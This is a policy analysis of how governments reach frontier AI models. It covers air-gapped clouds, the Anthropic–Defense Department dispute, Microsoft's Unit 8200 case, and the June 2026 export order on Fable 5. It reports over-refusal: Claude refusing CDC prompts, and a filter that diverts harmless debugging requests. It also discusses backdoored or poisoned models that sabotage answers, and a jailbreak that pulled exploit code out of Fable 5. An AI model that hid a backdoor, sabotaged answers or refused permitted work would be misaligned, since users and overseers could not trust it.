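Google's air-gapped cloud comes closest to moving a whole cloud service into the customer's building. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* says Google first checks the site's space, power and cooling, and a hardware partner then delivers complete racks of machines. Staff download the software on a connected computer, carry it in on a portable drive and compare its checksum, a digital fingerprint, with Google's to make sure nobody has changed it. Unlike Google's connected on-site product, this one never needs to connect to Google Cloud. Gemini became generally available on it in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). A Google vice president wrote on the site of WWT, a technology reseller, that the product is approved for American Secret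 and Top Secret work (*Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on premises*). The customer controls the machines and data but has to accept the models Google offers. In April 2026, Google Cloud advertised the latest models in Gemini Flash, its smaller, faster line, for air-gapped customers.

Microsoft's top-secret cloud works more like an ordinary hosted service on a disconnected network. Microsoft owns and runs the machines, and its *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* describes the top-secret regions as air-gapped. An agency on the right classified network can send requests through an API without installing anything, and Microsoft brings in newer models, which used to arrive slowly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it reached the top-secret cloud for testing 14 months later, in May 2024. GPT-4o took about eight months to get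 authorisation, which came in January 2025, as DefenseScoop reported. GPT-5.2 took five weeks. Microsoft offered it to ordinary customers on December 11, 2025, and *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) followed on January 15. At that point customers on Microsoft's classified clouds had a model three releases newer than the one announced for Venado, but they gave up possession of the weights, which stayed on Microsoft's machines.

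An agency that runs an open-weight model has to do the most work and gets the most freedom. Its staff download the weights outside, scan the files, carry them across the gap and install them. They can then study the activations, train the model on secret data and make as many copies as their hardware allows, subject to the model's licence. They can also switch to a better model when one appears. Chirag Dekate of the research firm Gartner told TechTarget that, before Google brought Gemini on site, companies that avoided cloud APIs had been limited to open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. The choice of open models has improved a lot since then. Based on memory alone, the full version of Inkling would need about 21 of Venado's 2,560 chips, less than 1% of the machine. But the agency would have to build its own filters and tools, and hire people with both AI skills and security clearances.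 A model with a hidden backdoor could also write faulty code or deliberately give a scientist a wrong answer, even though the air gap would stop it from sending secrets to its developer.

Microsoft lets American government customers run open-weight models on its cloud alongside OpenAI's, so they don't have to buy their own machines. Agencies that do this would depend on Microsoft for the hardware but not for permission to use the model.

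### Who can get a disconnected service

Microsoft's government clouds are closed to other countries. Microsoft restricts them to American federal, state, local and tribal bodies, their suppliers, and contractors that handle government data. It checks each customer before granting access. Its top-secret machines sit in buildings that meet the US government's standard for rooms holding secret intelligence, but a foreign ministry can't qualify by building a secure room of its own.

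Google sells to a wider group. Its early on-site customers included three Singaporean agencies, among them the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media. A friendly state with money, a suitable building and staff to maintain the servers therefore has a realistic chance of running Google's models on-site, even if it could never get OpenAI to deliver its weights in person.

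Smaller buyers may soon need less equipment. In April 2026, Cirrascale, an American cloud company, announced a version of Gemini that fits on a single server with eight NVIDIA chips. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the weights exist only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and that nobody can inspect or extract them, including the customer that owns the server (*Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026). He said that if someone tampers with the sealed environment, the machine shuts down, marks itself as compromised and has to go back to Cirrascale, Google or Dell, which makes the hardware.

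Driggers says customers can update Gemini by briefly connecting the server to Google over a private line. Customers that can never connect can have Cirrascale erase the server and replace it with one with the newer version. Driggers, who is selling the product, also promises "full blown Gemini" with nothing removed. A military buyer should find out whether a power cut erases the weights and how they would be restored, because a base under attack can't wait for a delivery.

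Cirrascale expects to sell to smaller countries where Google has no data centre. Google would still decide which of them may have the model, and American law could limit Google's choice. A state that the US government regards as hostile cannot expect any of these companies to supply it. But it can download the compressed version of Inkling, about 600 GB, onto one portable drive and copy it onto its own secret network, though it may struggle to buy the chips to run it.

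## Military and intelligence work: the Anthropic and Microsoft disputes

A military that uses an American company's AI model, on a classified network or over the internet, has to accept the company's rules or get them changed. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Five months earlier, Microsoft had disabled some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after journalists reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls.

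### What Anthropic allowed and refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next, and most of its account is undisputed. In March 2025 the Defense Department started using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

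Claude Gov came with fewer restrictions than the commercial version. The department could use it to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But the usage policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which generally means letting a machine choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department still gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

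The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk. He also made an almost opposite threat, to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without the bans. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

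The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and others that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth ordered the designation and told all military contractors to end any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the order to contractors. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and within days the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

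### Who should decide what is lawful enough?

The department mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a company should not have a veto. Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them.

The department's best evidence came from Emil Michael, its technology chief, who negotiated with Anthropic. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. An officer who wanted Claude to direct the defence against missiles arriving faster than people could pick targets would first have to phone Anthropic. The company may have meant the offer as a concession, but no commander could rely on it when planning.

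Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

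Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more general case for the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor staying inside essential military systems while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders can't be sure what the vendor will do.

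Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, given how serious a mistake would be. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records, shopping data and social media posts, but it would need thousands of analysts to combine them into profiles of millions of people. A model could do much of that work. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

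Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. More reliable models could end the argument about weapons, but better models would make surveillance more effective, and only Congress or the courts could settle that argument.

The department has a strong case for refusing to buy a product with limits it can't accept. Judge Lin agreed that the department could choose any vendor it liked. The harder question was whether it could treat Anthropic's limits as a security threat, which depended partly on what Anthropic could do to a model already in use.

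### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The two sides gave the courts very different descriptions of Anthropic's power over Claude on military systems.

| Question | Defense Department | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic stop or alter a model during an operation? | At first, yes. It later dropped this claim | No. It cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model |
| Can a deployed model change? | Yes, it could "drift" as Anthropic introduces new data | No, it stays the same until a new model replaces it |
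| Could a new version contain a hidden change? | Yes. This became its main argument | The department and cloud providers test every version before use |
| Can Anthropic see what the department asks? | It offered no evidence that Anthropic can | No |

In a March 2 memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a March 17 declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company would alter or shut off the department's use. A second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The department eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

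Anthropic said it hands a finished model to the department or a contractor and has no technical way to access it afterwards. It said it can't update Claude remotely, because changing the model's behaviour means training a new model and replacing the old one, and the department decides when to deploy the replacement. Lin found that nobody disputed this account.

Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than over Claude on its own API, where it can block a request or close an account. The power to stop a model belongs to whoever runs the servers. Lin's order deals only with Anthropic's powers, and the cloud companies can presumably still turn off their own servers.

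The department's remaining concern was "model poisoning", the possibility that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a future version of Claude. The department tests new models with prompts that imitate real work and compares their answers with those of earlier models and people. Such tests could miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. But the department gave Lin no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The same concern therefore applies to the OpenAI and xAI models that replaced Claude. The department treated Anthropic differently because it no longer trusted the company.

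The appeals court in Washington took the concern more seriously. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered Anthropic's denial that it had a "kill switch" by noting that the company shapes Claude when it trains each new version. The majority wrote that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Training gives Anthropic real but slow control. The company couldn't stop Claude in the middle of a battle, but it could decide what the next model would refuse, or not supply one. A military that kept the old model would gradually fall behind, as Los Alamos may be doing with o3.

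### Two laws and two opposite rulings

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic (2026) challenged them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
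| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| First decision | Suspended the designation on March 26 | Left the designation in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Struck it down on August 27 | Upheld it on September 25, by two votes to one |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The department's dealings with Anthropic after the designation also weakened its case. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports that the district court cited. Lin also found that the department had skipped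 required steps. For instance, its regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead.

The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law much more broadly. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority, Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that they didn't matter, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The majority also accepted that the department could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

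On free speech, the majority stressed the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the department acted only when contract negotiations failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same events, partly because Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric".

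Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law required deliberate subversion, and she warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

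On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

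The designation under the 2018 law stands until a court rules otherwise. It stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. The dispute also hurt the department, which had to replace a model that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities" and needed a long transition to do so.

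### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had more direct control over the Israeli military's use of its technology because it ran the machines. In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms ban the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company ordered an outside review.

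On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions used by one unit. It kept its other business with the ministry, and Smith said the decision would not affect its work protecting Israel and other countries in the region from cyberattacks.

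The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that the unit had held as much as 8,000 terabytes of data in the Netherlands and moved it out of the country within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about this, so the destination is uncertain.

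A connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could transfer 8,000 terabytes of data in about seven and a half days. Software built around Microsoft's AI services would take longer to rebuild elsewhere, so losing the AI subscriptions may have hurt the unit more than losing the storage.

Microsoft's ban on surveillance had little effect until journalists exposed the project. The company had promised not to read its customer's data, and Smith said it kept this promise during the review by relying on its own business records. A vendor that respects its customers' privacy can therefore miss a serious breach of its terms for years.

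### Four levers and where they stop working

The two disputes involve four different ways for a vendor to restrict a military customer.

A vendor can sue a customer who breaches contract terms restricting use, or refuse to renew, but the terms don't physically prevent a breach. Lin found that Anthropic's two bans applied to Claude Gov only as contract terms.

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who obtains the weights also gets the refusals. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. Even rare refusals can disrupt long tasks. If an AI agent needs 200 steps to plan a supply convoy, and the model wrongly refuses one step in 200 on average, the chance of finishing without a refusal is about 37% (0.995 to the power of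 200).

The remaining levers are the filters, which run outside the weights, and the power to stop the service, which Microsoft used.

The table shows what happens to each lever when the customer gets more control over the machines.

| Lever | Dedicated capacity | Classified deployment | Copy the state holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Work as usual | Still apply, but the vendor may not see a breach | Apply as licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
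| Trained refusals | Remain | Remain, though the vendor may supply a more permissive model | Remain until the state trains them away |
| Filters | Remain under the host's control | Depend on the agreement | The state decides |
| Stopping the service | The vendor or cloud partner can do it | Whoever runs the machines can do it | Nobody outside can do it, but the developer can withhold the next model |

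Dedicated capacity does almost nothing to stop a provider from cutting off a customer. If Unit 8200 had paid for its own row of servers in a Microsoft building, Microsoft could still have switched them off.

Vendors' powers vary much more in classified deployments, even when the customer is the same. Claude Gov has a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but the program can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. OpenAI kept control of its filters in its own agreement with the department. A government should therefore ask who operates the filters before it signs an agreement.

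The table's last column assumes an ordinary copy of the weights, not a sealed one like Google's on-site Gemini. A licence can still forbid military use of an ordinary copy, but the developer has few ways to enforce the ban abroad. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on Meta's open-weight Llama, whose terms prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to take the model back.

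### What prompts reveal

Military prompts can reveal a secret even when no single prompt contains it. For example, a naval planner might ask a hosted model to translate a foreign port's notices, then explain the local tides, then compare types of coastal radar. Each request looks routine, but someone who read all three in the host's logs could reasonably guess that the navy is planning a landing, and roughly where.

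Ordinary abuse monitoring makes this worse. Vendors' filters screen for requests about explosives, targets and cyberattacks, which are normal subjects for an army. Military prompts on an ordinary commercial service are therefore more likely than most to be read by a human reviewer, who probably has no security clearance.

Encryption and zero retention hide the text but not the level of use. Microsoft found evidence about Unit 8200 partly from how much storage and which AI services the ministry used. If an intelligence unit normally sends 2,000 requests a night and suddenly sends 20,000, the host can tell that something is happening without reading any of them. The unit could hide the change by sending dummy requests every night, but it would have to pay for computing it doesn't need.

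Anthropic can't see the prompts of Claude Gov users, which protects their secrets but also meant Anthropic couldn't tell whether the department was breaking the two bans. OpenAI's agreement handles this with engineers who have American security clearances, which may satisfy the Pentagon but wouldn't reassure a foreign army. If France planned an operation that Washington opposed, it would not want even Americans with security clearances to have access to its prompts.

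An army that runs its own copy of a model keeps the text and the traffic on its own network. It still needs logs so its inspectors can investigate an unlawful order or a leak.

### Are the vendor's limits worth keeping?

Some people see these limits as an advantage of hosting. Military secrecy makes it hard for courts, parliaments and journalists to notice abuse, and the people affected may have no say. For example, Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israel's national elections, so a supplier's terms gave them protection that Israeli politics might not have. A developer may also know better than a general where its model fails.

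Some people with military experience support this view. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from employees of OpenAI and Google. According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who urged a rehearing, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

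But if one vendor limits how its product is used, the customer may simply switch to another. Unit 8200 was reportedly considering a second cloud, and the Pentagon had other AI suppliers. A refusal still delays the customer and costs it money, and it can draw public attention to a practice, but it stops the practice only if the other capable vendors refuse too. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such refusals less likely in the United States, because a vendor that refuses now risks exclusion from defence work.

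Defence ministries also object on practical grounds, because they choose systems years before a war and need to know that those systems will work when they are most needed. By then, a new chief executive, a staff protest or pressure from its own government could lead a vendor to change its policy. Even a ministry that agrees with both of Anthropic's bans might worry that the company will add another.

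America's allies are in a weaker position than the Pentagon. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic with compulsion or exclusion, and either threat could cost the company billions. Estonia's defence minister has no comparable power over an American company. Estonia would also depend on the US government, which can restrict a vendor's foreign sales, as it did in June 2026 with an order against Anthropic's newest models.

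An army can weigh the risk of losing access to a hosted model against the lower performance of an open-weight model on its own machines. Suppose the hosted model completes 90% of tasks when it is available, and the open-weight model completes 75%. If p is the chance that the hosted model is unavailable when a task arrives, the two do equally well when 0.9(1 − p) = 0.75, so p is about 17%. For payroll and routine translation, the risk is surely far lower than that, so the hosted model is the better choice.

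The average number of failures is a poor guide for air defence. An army can work around 25 scattered failures in every 100 tasks, but it could lose the war if every task failed on the same night. Even if the chance of a cut-off were only 1 or 2%, it would be sensible for the army to accept the weaker model and train its staff on it before they need it.

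## Sudden loss of access: the US order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone worldwide, and Fable 5 stayed off for almost 19 days. Users had no warning, whereas vendors normally give customers months to prepare before retiring a model.

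### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

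On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon is one of the companies that host Claude.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models,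 including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

Five days later, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had lunch with President Trump and other G7 leaders at Évian in France. Info-Tech Research Group noted at the time that both models were still offline.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the order on both models on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1.

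### Reactions abroad

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when access was cut off. Nolan's report doesn't describe what the hospitals used it for. Users had had the model for only three days, so few could have built much around it. The same order a year after release would probably have done far more damage.

Some businesses may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing to. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, singles out companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. It recommends searching internal tools, sales platforms and coding systems for requests that still go to a suspended model.

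Politicians in Europe treated the episode as a warning about dependence and called for Europe to build or secure its own AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised the UK for putting safety rules ahead of building its own AI. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch", according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

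Anthropic made concessions of its own, promising the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale could make another sudden order less likely, because officials and developers would have an agreed way to separate minor flaws from dangerous ones.

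### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks denied that the action was connected to the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

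Officials also thought this model was unusually dangerous. One told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

Anthropic had warned in April that releasing Mythos could severely affect national security. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argues that the company therefore bears some responsibility if the government overreacted.

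Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model.

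Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had previously told the company of a national security threat. That account is hard to reconcile with the hours of calls that officials described, although Anthropic may have thought those calls were about a minor flaw.

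Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported examples were harmless, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked, which is what a security official would worry about. Anthropic says its review found no capability unique to Mythos, and that government researchers who later tested the old and new safeguards agreed both were extremely strong. If so, a short deadline for a new filter would probably have been enough, without a worldwide shutdown.

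### Treating a prompt as an export

Export controls traditionally apply to things that leave the country, such as a machine, a program or a technical drawing. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreigner inside the United States receives controlled technology. If a hospital in Leeds sends Fable 5 faulty software and gets back a corrected version, the weights never leave Anthropic's or its cloud partner's machines.

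The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had long treated this kind of use as outside its rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that foreigners could previously use software on an American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

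The June letter broke with that position by treating an AI model as a controlled item in its own right and access through an API as a release of that item, according to another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, supported the opposite view and were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that BIS lacked the power. That inference isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power an agency already claims.

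The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground justifies barring Chinese intelligence services much better than it justifies barring ordinary foreign users, such as a British hospital. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services might well want such a model, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign national.

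Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order on June 23, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act. Legion dropped the suit after its access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's own lawyers. The case ended without a ruling on whether a prompt can be an export.

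In the letter lifting the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Those commitments include detecting security risks, agreeing with the government on protocols for future models, and reporting malicious activity. Foreign customers are not party to these commitments but could lose access if Anthropic broke them.

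### The same name, a different filter

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a filter that Anthropic trained to catch the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that method more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic deliberately sets such filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request to build a chain of software exploits is clearly dangerous, while a request to find a weakness in a program could come from an attacker or the program's owner. If the filter blocks the ambiguous requests and some similar harmless ones, a jailbreak that gets slightly past it will probably reach only harmless material. Fable 5 already had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier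 flags even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Suppose the hospital's software team sends 1,000 debugging requests a week, and the new filter diverts 40 more of them than the old one. If Fable 5 would have solved 80% of those 40 and Opus 4.8 solves 60%, the team gets eight fewer working fixes a week. That is a small loss overall, but the diverted requests would probably cluster in the code that handles passwords and patient records, where the team most needs a strong model. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how often the filter wrongly diverts requests.

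A team that relied in July on its June 10 tests of Fable 5 would have been using a somewhat different product from the one it tested. It could not have kept the old filter or adjusted the new one. A team that held the weights could have done both, but it would also have had to fix new jailbreaks itself, which Anthropic did for its customers in about two weeks.

### Cloud partners and reserved machines

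Customers who bought access through cloud companies lost it too. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a notice preserved in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) by IsDown, a service that tracks outages. Google Cloud and Microsoft must also have cut off their customers, because Anthropic promised on June 30 to restore access on both, as well as on AWS. Anthropic gave no date for the cloud companies, saying only "as quickly as possible", so their customers may have waited longer than Anthropic's own.

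Dedicated capacity would almost certainly not have preserved access either. The order applied to the model and the nationality of its users, regardless of where the machines were, and AWS's notice made no exception for customers with reserved hardware.

Switching to Opus 4.8 was the easiest way to keep working. A customer with a tested fallback could have changed the model's name in its software and carried on with somewhat weaker results. Greenberg Traurig warns that even this switch may require reviewing internal policies, promises to customers, data rules and sector regulations. The hospital might have to show that its safety checks on Fable 5 also hold for Opus 4.8, which could take longer than the outage.

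### What a weight holder would have kept

If Britain's health service had obtained an ordinary copy of Fable 5's weights and run it on its own machines in Leeds, Anthropic could not have switched that copy off. But the Commerce Department's letter also required a licence for any "transfer (in-country)", which in American export law means a change in who uses an item, or what it is used for, within the same foreign country. The health service could probably have kept using the copy in Leeds, but it would have needed American permission to give another copy to a hospital in Manchester.

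Even letting Manchester send prompts to the machine in Leeds might have needed a licence, since remote access counted as a release of the model under the letter. Giving foreign staff access could have needed one too. The Commerce Department's letter of June 30, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also removed the licence requirement for "deemed reexport", which means giving controlled technology to a citizen of a third country, such as an Indian engineer working in Leeds. The United States might struggle to enforce these rules against a British public body, but it could refuse to sell that body anything else.

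A downloaded open-weight model is in a much better legal position. American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a control on model weights that covered only certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

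If the hospital had been running Inkling on its own server, the order would not have interrupted its work on June 12, but it would have been using a weaker model for the rest of the year. Opus 4.8 was still available during those 19 days, so having its own copy of Inkling would have helped the hospital little. The copy would be far more valuable if an order covered all of Anthropic's models, or those of every American company.

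### The November rule on chips

Running weights requires chips, and the United States controls those too. In November 2026 it restricted some customers' use of chips even when they bring their own models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre worldwide that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Those companies' foreign subsidiaries also count.

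If a Chinese developer writes its own training code, trains its models on rented chips in Malaysia and holds every weight, no AI vendor can withdraw its models. But the owner of the data centre may still have to stop serving the developer. A data centre that was already providing such services before the rule took effect on November 19 has 90 days to get a licence, or it faces restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

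The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. That many chips could run about 95 copies of the compressed version of Inkling, but would be far too few to train a leading model quickly. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among them.

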